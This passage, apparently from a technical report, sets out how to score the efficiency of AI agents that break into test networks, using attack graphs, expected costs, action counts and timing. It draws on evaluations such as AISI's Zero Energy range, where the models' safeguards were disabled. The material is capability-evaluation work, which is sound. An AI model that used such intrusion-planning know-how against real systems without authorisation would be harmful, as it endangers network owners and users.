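NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many test networks are small enough for an exact answer. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues compute it with a binary decision diagram, which turns the graph into a series of yes-or-no questions about which steps an attack includes. In their example, the attacker needs two things. Step a or step b provides the first, and step b or step c provides the second. Steps a, b and c cost 3, 2 and 4, respectively.

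Adding the lowest cost of each need gives 2 + 2 = 4, which counts step b twice because it is the cheaper option for both. The diagram branches first on whether the attack includes b. If it does, both needs are met at a cost of 2. If it doesn't, the attacker must take both a and c, at a cost of 7. The correct minimum is therefore 2.

The diagram merges questions that lead to the same situation, so it is often much smaller than a list of all possible attacks. Computation time is proportional to the diagram's size, which can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. The size also depends on the order of the questions, and there are only rules of thumb for choosing that order. Breaking the graph into modules helps. If a part of the network connects to the rest through a single node, evaluators can calculate that part's cost once and replace the part with that number.

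Where even this is too slow, evaluators can calculate lower and upper bounds on C\*. They get the lower bound by running Knuth's algorithm but counting only the most expensive precondition of each step, which gives 13 + 1 = 14 in the first example with H. They get the upper bound by taking the attack that the ordinary version finds and counting each step once, which gives 16. An agent whose route costs 20 then has a cost ratio between 1.25 and 1.43. But in the second example the bounds are 9 and 17, too far apart to be much use for judging an agent.

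Counting a step twice doesn't change an attack's score when the score is that of its single most demanding step, because the maximum of 7 and 7 is 7. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that scoring each branch separately gives exact results for measures of this kind, such as the skill an attacker needs or the duration of an attack whose steps all run in parallel.

### Steps that can fail

So far, every step has worked on the first attempt. Suppose instead that each attempt costs t and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. If E is the expected cost of completing the step, the attacker pays t for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is back where it began. So

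E = t + (1 − p)E, which gives E = t / p.

A step that costs 4 and works half the time has an expected cost of 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8. A step that costs 6 and works nine times in ten has an expected cost of 6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 6.7, so it is the better choice even though each attempt costs more. Expected costs add up along a route, so evaluators can divide each step's weight t by its probability of success p and run the same algorithms as before.

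Tung and colleagues have a language model assign each exploit a confidence score, but a score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the exploit succeeds in half of all attempts. It is safer to estimate each step's success rate from repeated trials, though this takes more trials than one might expect. If the first step works in 10 of 20 trials, the standard error on its success rate is 11 percentage points. If its true rate were one standard error higher, at 61%, its expected cost would be 6.6, slightly less than the other step's 6.7, so 20 trials aren't enough to tell which step has the lower expected cost.

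The formula also assumes that every attempt at a step has the same chance of success, even after earlier failures. But many failures have a lasting cause, such as a security update already installed on the machine, and retrying won't help. For such a step, a probability of 0.5 means that it works on half of all networks. Evaluators can test whether it works on their network and keep or delete the edge accordingly, but an attacker who can't look inside the network has to try the step without knowing whether it can work.

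Suppose a step costs 4 and has a 50% chance of working, retrying it never helps, and a reliable alternative costs 10. Trying the uncertain step first costs 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 on average, which is less than going straight to the alternative. The actual cost is 4 if the step works and 14 if it doesn't, while an attacker who knew the outcome in advance would take a route costing 4 or 10. A reference graph with tested edges gives the cost under full knowledge, but a plan with branches gives a fairer standard for an attacker who doesn't know which steps will work.

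In 2005, researchers in automated penetration testing began to treat network attacks as a planning problem. The 2008 planning competition included cybersecurity problems in which an insider could, for example, look over a colleague's shoulder. In these models, the result of every action was certain. *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios* (Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes, 2013) gave each action a probability of success as well as a cost. Its planner is built from two basic operations, one for choosing among alternatives and one for combining steps that must all succeed.

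Let t be the time a step takes and p its probability of success. If the attacker can try each of several alternatives only once, trying them from the lowest t / p to the highest minimizes the expected time. For steps that must all succeed, *Research Directions in Automated Pentesting* (Sarraute, 2011) orders them by t / (1 − p), again from the lowest, so that steps likely to fail come early. Suppose an attack needs two steps, one that takes 10 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time and another that takes 20 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. Their scores are 100 and 40, so the second goes first. The expected time until the attacker has either finished both or failed is then 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 minutes, compared with 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 minutes in the other order.

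Both orders take 30 minutes if both steps succeed, so a good order improves an agent's cost ratio only in runs where the agent fails at this point and reaches the goal another way.

The model here that most closely resembles an AI agent's actual situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, which accounts for what the attacker doesn't know about the network. It assigns probabilities to the possible networks and treats a scan as an action that has a cost and rules some of them out. Exact solutions are practical only for very small networks, so the workable choice for most evaluators is a model that assumes full knowledge of the network and uses tested edges.

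Chance can also make a single run misleading. If C\* is the expected cost of 6.7 and an agent takes the less reliable step, its cost is only 4 when the first attempt works, for a ratio of 0.60. Over many runs, the same agent would average a cost of 8, for a ratio of 8 ÷ 6.7 = 1.20. When the reference is an expected cost, the agent's cost should be an average over repeated runs.

### When the graph lacks a route

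All these algorithms find the cheapest route in the graph, which is the cheapest route in the network only if the graph is complete. Completeness can be hard to achieve. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy range, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI says the models still identified attack paths it had not intentionally placed.

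The agents started with a connection to the network but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Both Astra models did so in every run except one, which an infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI thought more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped it. According to Zorz, the agents formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A reference graph compiled from a list of known weaknesses would not have included any steps the agents invented.

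AISI notes that a router misconfiguration in this range effectively gave the agents a foothold from the start. If the reference graph starts outside the network while the agents start partly inside it, C\* is too high. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, and each would need its own C\*.

The range was also easier in some respects than a well-defended company's network. AISI turned off one of Windows's built-in protections because it didn't work well with the range's virtual machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Some steps in a graph of Zero Energy might therefore be impossible elsewhere. Automated protection was running, but neither people nor an AI responded to alerts, so making noise did little to hinder the agents. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in but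 also less to search. AISI also disabled the models' own safeguards, which limits what can be concluded about public use of the models but doesn't change the graph.

If there is no planted solution, evaluators can build a graph from the steps agents took in successful runs, and should combine steps from different runs. Suppose one agent reaches machine B in 20 minutes and needs another 90 to reach the goal, while a second agent takes 60 minutes to reach B and 30 from there. The runs took 110 and 90 minutes, but the first agent's route to B followed by the second agent's route to the goal would take 20 + 30 = 50 minutes.

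This reference is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because all the agents may have missed a cheaper route. An agent's real cost ratio is therefore at least as high as the computed one, and evaluators should report a ratio of 1.8 as "at least 1.8". The reference also depends on which agents took part, the weakness Seipp identified in planning scores. This may be unavoidable for a range like Zero Energy, but a search by human experts with full access to the network would reduce the problem.

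### How reliable are automatically built graphs?

Software can also build an attack graph from scans of the network. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, tested this on 54 practice tasks that each require breaking into a web application. Three scanners collected facts about the target, a language model helped write rules about what an attacker can do with them, and the logic program MulVAL combined the facts and rules into possible attack paths. The median task took 24.9 seconds.

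Every task produced a graph with at least one path to the goal. Stevanovic and Wachter compared these paths with the types of vulnerability that each task requires, and found that 28 graphs contained all the required types, 2 contained some and 24 contained none. Four tasks required more than one type and so most resemble a multi-step intrusion. The software fully covered one of them. A type may be absent because a scanner missed the evidence, the software translated it wrongly, or the rules don't include that type of attack.

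On average, 83.9% of a graph's paths involved none of the vulnerabilities the task required. Stevanovic and Wachter point out that some of these paths might be valid alternatives the task's designers never considered, but nobody tested them. An automatically built graph can therefore make C\* too high if it misses steps, or too low if it includes steps that don't work.

*GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a related limit in attack graphs for cars. In 320 experiments based on four real attacks, language models could generate the broad tactics of an attack but needed a human expert for the details of individual steps. Those details determine how many actions or minutes a step takes, so a graph with the right outline could still have unreliable weights. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones may do better.

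Tung and colleagues filter out false steps by testing each exploit before adding it to the graph. They run it from a machine in the same part of the network as the target, so that a failure can't be due to a blocked connection. The attacking agent has to create a particular file on the target. The software then uses its own administrative access to check that the file exists, because language models are unreliable at judging their own success. Evaluators can do the same, since they own their test networks. The test can't find steps that nobody has thought of.

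### What a ratio below 1 means

A cost ratio below 1 can have causes other than a missing edge. The graph may give an edge too high a weight, the run may have been lucky, the agent and the reference may have different starting or finishing points, or the evaluators may have made a computation error, such as counting H twice. Evaluators can usually identify the cause from a list of the agent's steps. If the agent took a step that isn't in the graph, an edge is missing. If all its steps are in the graph but one cost less than its recorded weight, either the weight is too high or the agent was lucky, and evaluators can find out which by running more trials of that step.

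The graph may be incomplete even when an agent's ratio is above 1. Suppose the graph gives a minimum of 4 actions, and an agent finds a 2-action shortcut missing from the graph but also takes 5 unnecessary actions. Its ratio is 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75, which looks unremarkable, although its true ratio is 7 ÷ 2 = 3.50. Evaluators should therefore compare the steps of every successful run with the graph, whatever its ratio.

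Steps that are in the graph but don't work are harder to detect, because they only raise ratios. In the example network, the cheapest route by actions goes through C and takes 4 actions. If the step from C to G didn't work, the true minimum would be the 6 actions of the route through A. Agent X, which took that route in exactly 6 actions, would get a ratio of 1.50 instead of 1.00. No agent would get a ratio below 1.00, so the results wouldn't reveal the error. Evaluators can find it only by testing the steps on the cheapest route themselves.

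### Correcting the graph and rescoring

When a run contains a step that the graph lacks or overprices, evaluators can proceed as follows.

1. Reset the network, put a tester in the position from which the agent took the step, and repeat the step several times.
2. Record everything the step requires, what the attacker gains from it, how often it works, and its cost under every weight in use.
3. Decide whether the step is a legitimate part of the test or a fault in the range.
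4. If it stays, add the edge or correct its weight, and recompute C\* for every weight. A shortcut that saves actions may or may not save minutes.
5. Rescore every agent, and publish the scores with a version number for the graph.

If the evaluators decide in the third step to repair the range instead, rescoring isn't enough. Any agent that used the fault has to run again on the repaired network, because nobody knows what it would have done without the fault. Agents that never used the fault may still have spent time exploring it, so rerunning them too is safer.

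Suppose an agent U finds a second way from A to G in the example network that takes 5 minutes instead of 20. U then reaches the goal in 15 minutes, and C\* falls from 30 to 15.

| Agent | Minutes | Cost ratio before | Cost ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 15 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| X | 30 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| W | 70 | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| Y | 80 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| Z | 90 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| V | 120 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

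Every ratio doubles, so the ranking on this network stays the same. The capped efficiency scores change more. U and X both scored 1 before the correction, and X now scores 0.5.

Correcting the ratios on one network can change how agents rank by their average across several networks. Suppose one agent has ratios of 1 and 4 on two networks, and another has 2 and 2.5. Their mean ratios are 2.5 and 2.25, so the second agent leads. If a correction doubles both agents' ratios on the first network, the means become 3 and 3.25, and the first agent leads. An evaluator who rescored only the agent that found the shortcut would miss the change in ranking.

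A new edge lowers C\* but doesn't change the reference cost of the other agents' routes, so it raises their route factors. Correcting a weight can also change an agent's execution factor. If the step from S to A takes 4 minutes instead of 10, the cheapest route takes 24 minutes. Agent X, which spent 30 minutes on that route, keeps a route factor of 1.00, but its execution factor rises from 1.00 to 1.25.

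## Counting actions

The simplest edge weight is the number of actions a step takes. Evaluators can count them in the log kept by the harness, the software that runs the agent. But studies differ in what they count as one action, and the choice can change which agent ranks higher.

### What counts as one action

Evaluators can count at several levels, from the finest to the coarsest:

- A shell command is one instruction that a computer executes. Singer and colleagues define it by the machine it runs on, its name, its parameters and its output.
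- A tool call is one request from the model to the harness, for instance to run something in a terminal. It may contain a single command or a script with hundreds.
- A model turn is one response from the model, which may include several tool calls or none.
- A high-level task is an instruction such as "scan this network", which other software turns into commands.

In Singer and colleagues' system, Incalmo, the planning model chooses among five high-level tasks. It writes its choices as a short program, which can include a loop, so a single response can take over several machines. In one variant, a second language model carried out each task, with a limit of ten interactions. Counting only the planner's turns could then miss up to ten model turns per task.

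The unit can also affect whether the agent succeeds. Singer and colleagues built a version of Incalmo whose model chose among 19 low-level tasks, such as reading a file, instead of the five high-level ones. This version failed on all ten networks in the comparison, whichever of ten models it used. With the high-level tasks, the models succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. Evaluators therefore have to let each agent use its own kind of action and convert the counts to a common unit afterwards.

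The minimum is hard to define when the unit is coarse, such as a tool call or a turn. Someone who knows the network in advance could put the whole cheapest route into one script and run it with one tool call. C\* would then be 1 on every network, and the cost ratio would equal the agent's number of calls. Evaluators who use these units need a rule for how much the reference may pack into each one. For example, they could start a new call whenever a command needs something that an earlier command revealed.

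### How the unit changes the ranking

Suppose each step in the example network also needs five routine commands, such as checking what access the attacker now has. An evaluator who counts these commands adds 5 to the original weight of every edge.

| Agent | Steps on route | Actions | Cost ratio | Actions with 5 more per step | New cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 | 1.50 | 16 | 1.14 |
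| Y | 2 | 14 | 3.50 | 24 | 1.71 |
| Z | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 14 | 1.00 |
| W | 3 | 13 | 3.25 | 28 | 2.00 |

Y and W swap ranks because W's route has three steps and Y's has two, so W incurs the overhead one more time. With k extra actions per step, Y takes 14 + 2k actions and W takes 13 + 3k. They tie when k is 1, and Y takes fewer actions when k is larger.

In general, if an agent's route has n steps and the cheapest route has n\*, an overhead of k per step changes the ratio from C / C\* to

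(C + kn) / (C\* + kn\*)

As k grows, this approaches n / n\*, which depends only on the number of steps. The ratios of X, Y and Z would all approach 1, and W's would approach 1.5.

The formula assumes that the route with the fewest actions stays the same, but the overhead can change that too. A route with five steps of 1 action each takes 5 actions, and a route with two steps of 4 actions each takes 8. With 2 more actions per step, the totals are 15 and 12, so the two-step route now takes fewer actions. Evaluators have to search for the route with the fewest actions again whenever they add the same number of actions to every step.

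Multiplying every weight by the same number has none of these effects. If every action consists of exactly three commands, counting commands triples both C and C\* and leaves their ratio unchanged. Adding a constant to the weight of every edge does change the ratio. A change of unit multiplies every weight by the same number only if every action contains the same number of smaller ones, which is unlikely when some tool calls run a single command and others run a script.

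Even when overhead doesn't change the ranking, it makes agents look more alike. X still takes two more actions than Z, but its ratio falls from 1.50 to 1.14. A harness that requires a lot of bookkeeping therefore gives lower ratios for the same mistakes than one that requires little. Evaluators also have to include the overhead in both the agent's count and the reference count. If they include it only in the agent's count, Z gets a ratio of 14 ÷ 4 = 3.50 for a perfect run.

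### Comparing commands with a reference solution

To find out why existing agents failed, Singer and colleagues compared their commands with each network's reference solution, which contained the minimal command sequence, written by hand, and the output of each command. If an agent's output contained the same keywords as the reference output, such as the identifier of the right vulnerability, they credited the agent with the corresponding task. They also reviewed the logs by hand, since an agent might complete a task in a way that produces different keywords.

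They then labeled an agent's command irrelevant if its name and the machine it ran on didn't appear in any command of the reference solution. They first checked that the command wasn't part of a valid solution they had overlooked. They counted each remaining command as correct if it had the right parameters and no syntax errors.

The best existing system tested was ExpertPromptShell, a language model with access to a terminal and a prompt written with help from a security expert. Between 47% and 90% of its commands were irrelevant, such as attempts to guess passwords or attack services that had no weakness. It used incorrect commands for between 6% and 41% of the relevant tasks.

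These ranges cover three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on two networks, the Equifax replica and a chain in which each machine holds the credentials for another. Singer and colleagues chose these networks because ExpertPromptShell did best on them, so the figures could be worse elsewhere. All three models are now far behind the best, and newer ones probably waste less.

The paper's units aren't entirely consistent. The 47–90% range is for commands in the text but for tasks in the caption of the corresponding figure. The networks require between 5 and 104 tasks according to the main text, but an appendix lists 246 for the Equifax replica. The two counts may use different definitions of a task.

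The share of irrelevant commands in a successful run sets a minimum for its cost ratio. If a share w of the commands is irrelevant, the rest must number at least C\*, the number of commands in the cheapest route. The cost ratio is therefore at least 1 / (1 − w), which is 1.89 when w is 47% and 10 when w is 90%. Most ExpertPromptShell runs failed, so they have no cost ratio.

The true ratio could be much higher than this minimum, because the classification doesn't detect repetition. In another of the experiments, a small model running Incalmo infected all 15 of a network's external web servers twice. The second round was unnecessary, but all its commands could be classified as relevant, since the same commands on the same machines may appear in the reference. Some commands classified as irrelevant, though, are exploration that an attacker without a map of the network can't avoid.

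### The same attack in a larger network

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much effort agents spend on exploration. Its benchmark, RangeBench, is built from 287 attack chains, each of which requires the agent to break into three machines in a row. Every chain appears in four networks of different sizes. The larger networks contain more machines that have no role in the attack, while the chain stays the same.

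The shortest route should therefore take the same number of actions in all four networks, unless an added machine opens a shortcut in one of them. Jiang and colleagues had an agent complete the intended attack in every network, but they note that this doesn't rule out other ways in.

The table gives the median number of tool calls per run, by the approximate number of machines the agent could see.

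| Model | 7 machines | 12 machines | 31 machines | 50 machines | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 104 | 125 | 151 | 177 | 70% |
| GLM-5.2 | 110 | 133 | 159 | 189 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 114 | 139 | 168 | 198 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 70 | 80 | 94 | 106 | 51% |

The agents used far more calls in the larger networks, even though Jiang and colleagues had told them which services to target, the known vulnerabilities in those services and the credentials they would need. Kimi-K3's median number of calls rose by 52 when the network grew from 12 machines to 50, or about 1.4 calls for each additional machine. This would be consistent with an agent that briefly checks most of what it can see.

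If the minimum number of calls is the same in all four networks, it cancels out of the comparison, and Kimi-K3's ratio of actual to minimum calls is 1.7 times as high in the largest network as in the smallest. The extra calls raise the execution factor, since the intended route hasn't changed.

However, the medians include failed runs. From the smallest network to the largest, Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, and the other models' rates fell by a similar amount, so a larger share of failures could explain part of the increase in calls. GPT-5.6-Luna made the fewest calls but also had the lowest success rate, and Jiang and colleagues link this to its tendency to stop early. To calculate proper cost ratios, evaluators would need call counts from successful runs only.

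The counts also can't be converted into model turns. Jiang and colleagues stopped each run after 300 turns or an hour but report only tool calls, and a turn may contain more than one.

### Steps, rounds and queries in other studies

Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, count steps in a simulated network. There are five kinds of step: scanning a network, finding services, finding data, exploiting a service, and copying data out. Each step stands for work that could take many commands on a real machine.

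In this game, an agent gets 100 points for success and loses 1 for each step. The highest possible score is 95, so the minimum must be 5 steps, presumably one of each kind. An agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b won 250 of 263 games. Its wins took 27.8 steps on average, about 5.6 times the minimum, and its fastest took 8 steps, 1.6 times the minimum. The agent can act only on things it has already discovered, so this minimum includes some exploration, unlike a reference that assumes full knowledge.

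A different agent, which learned by trial and error in similar networks, averaged only 10.3 steps per win but won about 2% of its games. With failures counted as 0, its efficiency score is at most about 0.02, while the language-model agent's is at least 0.17. The step count also leaves out the 5,000 practice games the learning agent played beforehand.

*Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts rounds instead. In each round, the system assembles the information for the model, the model chooses an action, and the system records the result. The paper's own agent, Intentest, needed about 7 rounds per solved task, compared with about 12 for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and 23.6 for VulnBot, a system of several cooperating agents. All three used the same underlying model.

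The comparison with Claude Code may mix two units. Claude Code was instructed to count its own steps and to treat each independent attempt, such as a Python script, as one. If the figure of 12 comes from that count, a long script counts as a single round, and the figure is reliable only if the model counted correctly. The agents also solved different sets of tasks. Intentest solved 88.2% of the tasks and Claude Code 41.2%, and the additional tasks Intentest solved were probably harder.

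Wang and colleagues avoided both problems when they tested a component of Intentest that suggests what to try next. They used the same model and the same unit with the component on and off, and the agent solved exactly the same tasks. With the component off, it needed 11 rounds on average instead of 7, or about 1.6 times as many.

*Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* counts queries to a model that only suggests commands, which a person then runs. With GPT-4, the newer of the paper's two agents averaged 7 queries per subtask and the older one averaged 19. But the older agent also uses queries to revise its task list, which the newer one keeps in ordinary code. Some of the reduction may therefore come from using fewer queries for bookkeeping and not from choosing attacks better. Both matter to someone who pays for the model, but a defender who wants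 to know how direct the attack was should count commands.

A reader can't compare 27.8 steps in one study with 7 rounds in another or 7 queries per subtask in a third. Even dividing each count by its own minimum wouldn't make them fully comparable, because overhead changes the ratio.

### A simulator with fixed costs

In a simulator, the evaluators define the actions and set their costs. Schwartz (2020) wrote the Network Attack Simulator (NASim) to test automated penetration-testing agents. *Welcome to Network Attack Simulator’s documentation!* describes NASim as lightweight and high-level, and says it doesn't replicate every detail of an attack on a real system. A configuration file lists the machines, the connections between them, and the cost of every scan and exploit. Each exploit also has a probability of success.

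Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues (2026), in *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations*, print a sample configuration in which every scan and exploit costs 1, so the total cost is simply the number of actions. One of its two valuable machines is directly reachable from outside. An attacker can break into it with an exploit that works 70% of the time and then gain full control with a second that works 90% of the time. If the chances are the same on every attempt, the expected cost is

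1 ÷ 0.7 + 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 2.54 actions

This assumes that the attacker knows which exploits to use. An agent that first scans the machine for its services, operating system and running programs takes 3 more actions, for a total of 5.54 and a cost ratio of 2.18. It makes no mistakes, so in this small example the whole excess comes from not knowing the network. A planner with access to the configuration file can do the same calculation for an entire network.

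NASim also has a function that returns the minimum number of hops needed to reach the target. This number can be smaller than C\*, because a hop from one machine to the next can take several actions. The function was called "get_minimum_actions" until May 2023, when Schwartz renamed it to refer to minimum hops, to better reflect what it does. If the target is three hops away and each hop needs one scan and two exploits, the minimum is 9 actions. An evaluator who used the number of hops as C\* would give a perfect agent a ratio of 9 ÷ 3 = 3.

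NASim's *Benchmark Scenarios* distinguishes fixed networks, which are the same every time, from generated ones. In a generated network, the firewall settings and the exploits' chances of success can change with the random seed, even if the number of machines stays the same. Evaluators who use generated networks have to recompute C\* for each seed.

### When to use action counts

Action counts are easy to collect because the log already contains the actions. Two evaluators who apply the same rule to the same log will get the same number. A slow computer or a busy model provider doesn't change the count, and nobody has to judge how hard each step was. Action counts are often enough for comparing two versions of one agent in the same harness.

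The main objection to counting actions is that an agent can do a lot in one action. If one agent checks 50 machines with 50 separate tool calls and another checks them with a loop in a single script, they have done the same work, but the first is counted as taking 50 actions and the second as taking one. Counting tool calls also gives developers a reason to combine them, which improves the score without making the attack more direct.

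Counting every command that a script runs, including each pass through a loop, mostly solves this problem, but a single scanning command can still contact thousands of addresses. Evaluators have to choose one level of detail for counting and use it for both the reference and the agent. They also need to decide whether to count malformed commands. They probably should, since the agent put effort into them and the reference contains none.

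Another objection is that a harmless lookup counts as much as an attack. Suppose one agent makes 18 lookups and 2 attacks, and another makes 5 lookups and 10 attacks. The second looks better, with 15 actions against 20. If an attack counts as 3 and a lookup as 1, the first agent looks better, with a total of 24 against 35. NASim supports such weights, but someone has to choose them, so the count then depends on that person's judgement. It is safer to publish the numbers of lookups and attacks separately, along with the total and the counting rule.

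## Measuring time

Measuring elapsed time settles some of the arguments about what counts as one action, because a script that does more usually takes longer to run. But elapsed time also includes the time the agent spends waiting for its own model to answer, so it depends partly on the model provider's equipment, which is unrelated to the route.

### What the clock includes

The wall-clock time of a run, from its start until the agent reaches the goal, has several parts:

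- Model latency is the time between sending the model a request and getting its answer.
- Tool time is the time that scans, logins and other commands take to run.
- Event time goes on waiting for something to happen in the network, such as an hourly backup that the next step depends on.
- Overhead comes from the test equipment, for instance when runs queue for a shared machine.

*Setting Limits*, part of the manual for AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, distinguishes clock time from working time. Working time excludes most overhead, including queues, retries after a provider rejects a request, and waits for a person to approve a tool call. It includes the latency of every successful call and the time a command spends only waiting for the backup, because Inspect treats a running command as work. The figure can be too high, because with some providers Inspect can't separate retries from the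 final answer, or too low, because it omits work that continues in the background during a wait.

Event time makes a step's weight depend on when the agent arrives. If the backup runs 60 minutes into the test, agents that are ready for it after 10 and 55 minutes both continue at minute 60, so the faster one gains nothing from its speed. Dijkstra's algorithm still finds the minimum in such a graph, as long as arriving earlier never means finishing a step later. Evaluators also have to start every run at the same point in the network's schedule, or an agent that happens to start shortly before an event will seem more efficient than it is.

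### How serving speed passes for skill

Suppose an agent takes the route through A in the example network. This route needs 30 minutes of tool time, and the agent makes 60 model calls along the way. The 30-minute reference does not include model latency.

| Seconds per call | Model latency | Tool time | Total | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 min | 30 min | 35 min | 1.17 |
| 60 | 60 min | 30 min | 90 min | 3.00 |

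The agent makes the same decisions in both rows, but with slow calls its ratio is 3.00, the same as for agent Z, whose route really was three times as long. An agent that took W's 70-minute route with 60 fast calls would finish in 75 minutes, before the agent with slow calls, despite choosing a much worse route.

Latency can change from hour to hour even for one model. *Infrastructure noise*, an unofficial rewording of a post by Anthropic, reports anecdotally and without numbers that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because traffic slows the models' responses. If traffic can push some runs past a time limit, it presumably also changes the times of the runs that finish.

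Evaluators who log the parts separately can recompute the total with a standard latency. At 10 seconds per call, both runs take 40 minutes and have a ratio of 1.33. A fixed time per output token would be fairer than a fixed time per call, which is the same for a one-line answer and a long chain of reasoning. Neither correction works if the delay changed what happened in the network, for example if a login expired while the model was answering.

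A defender still needs the uncorrected time. An attack that takes 35 minutes leaves less time to respond than one that takes 90, whatever the reason for the difference.

### Success weighted by Completion Time

Robotics researchers had to decide whether a reference time should allow for what the agent is physically able to do. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, replaced the path lengths in SPL with times:

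SCT = S · T / max(C, T)

S marks success or failure as in SPL, C is the time the agent took, and T is the shortest time that agent could have taken to reach the goal.

Yokoyama and colleagues proposed the measure because the shortest path is not always the fastest. Their simulated robots moved at up to 0.25 metres per second and turned at up to 10 degrees per second. A right-angle turn on the spot therefore takes 9 seconds, long enough to travel 2.25 metres. A robot that can curve around a corner without stopping may travel further and still arrive sooner, but its SPL score is lower because of the extra distance. When they put their agents on a real robot, the one that could curve was 35% faster than the one that had to stop to turn, although both had the same top speeds. Similarly, the route with the fewest actions in the example network is the slowest.

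They adapted a path-finding algorithm called RRT\* to obtain T. It picks random points in the open space and connects each one to the nearby point through which the robot can reach it soonest. If a new point offers a quicker way to an older one, the algorithm reroutes the older one through it. The best path found approaches the fastest possible as the number of points grows. Their version simplifies some of the robot's movements and overestimates some of the times, so T may be slightly too long.

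T depends on the agent's own abilities, and the equivalent for an intrusion agent would include its model's latency. Suppose the route through A takes at least 20 calls. At 60 seconds per call, the shortest possible time is 50 minutes, and the slow agent's ratio falls from 3.00 to 1.80. At 5 seconds per call, the shortest possible time is 31.7 minutes, and the fast agent's ratio is 1.11. The ratios are closer than before but still differ, because 40 unnecessary calls waste more time when each call is slow.

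This adjustment gives two agents on the same network different denominators. The result measures how well each agent used the speed it had, but no longer shows which one got in first. A standard latency keeps the denominator the same, so it is better for ranking agents. However, a slow model might be right to choose a route with longer scans and fewer decisions, and only the adjusted reference would account for that.

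### Parallel work

Suppose an attack has two branches, which take 40 and 30 minutes, and both must finish before a 10-minute final step. One worker needs 80 minutes, but two need only 50 because they can work on the branches at the same time. If evaluators divide the team's 50 minutes by the single worker's 80, the team scores 0.63, as though it had found a shortcut the evaluators had missed.

The denominator should be the shortest schedule, meaning the least time in which the stated number of workers could complete a successful attack. For two workers that is 50 minutes, so the team's ratio is 1.00. A third worker wouldn't shorten the schedule, because the final step has to come after the 40-minute branch.

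No schedule can be shorter than the longest chain of dependent steps, or shorter than the total work divided by the number of workers. But the shortest schedule may be longer than both. With branches of 40, 30 and 30 minutes and two workers, the longest chain is 50 minutes and the total work divided by two is 55. The best schedule takes 70 minutes, because one worker has to do both 30-minute branches. Finding the shortest schedule is NP-hard in general, although evaluators can try every option on a small graph. If there are always enough workers, the shortest schedule takes as long as the longest chain.

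The number of workers can also change which attack is fastest. If the network offers another attack whose steps must be done one after another and take 60 minutes in total, that attack is the fastest for one worker but not for two.

Evaluators need to define a worker carefully, because one agent can run a long scan in the background while doing something else. If the 40-minute branch is nearly all scanning, a single agent can finish the attack in about 50 minutes. The number of commands that may run at once is therefore a better limit to state than the number of agents.

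Complete attempts can also run in parallel. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours don't fit into four days one after another, so at least some of them must have overlapped. If all twelve had started together and stopped at the first success, the attack would have taken 5.3 hours, the length of the fastest run. That run cost about $50, so the total would have been around $600 if the others had cost the same per hour. Compared with a single median run, which cost $168, the group would have taken about a third of the time and cost about three and a half times as much, assuming that twelve copies wouldn't disrupt each other on one network.

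That calculation gives every copy a full budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined splitting a fixed number of tokens among several shorter attempts. Splitting worked worst on tasks such as programming, where the agent changes an environment and builds on earlier changes, as it also does in an intrusion.

### Where to get the reference time

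The most direct way to measure C\* in minutes is to script the commands of the fastest known route, run the script several times on the test network, and take the median time. This replay includes tool time and event time but no thinking time, so an agent that calls a model along the way will normally score above 1.

A replay also assumes that the attacker already knows the weaknesses, which can save a lot of time. *BountyBench* (2025) timed agents on 40 real software weaknesses and varied how much the agents knew beforehand. One agent took a total of 1,163 minutes with no information, 1,104 when told only the type of each weakness, and 679 with a full report of each one. A second agent's total fell from 1,850 minutes with no information to 480 with full reports. These totals cover the last attempt at every task, whether or not it succeeded, so they give only a rough estimate of how much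 time the knowledge saves.

For a range with no known solution, such as Zero Energy, evaluators can use the fastest agent so far as the reference. The resulting ratios are lower bounds, as they are with a graph built from agents' own runs.

| Zero Energy run | Hours | Model cost | Cost per hour | Time ratio, at least | Money ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 | about $50 | $9.40 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
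| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 | $168 | $10.90 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 | $429 | $10.10 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

The reference here is a single run, which may have been lucky or used a model that was responding unusually quickly. Replaying that run's successful steps from a script would remove the model's latency and probably give a much shorter reference time.

### Human times and their weaknesses

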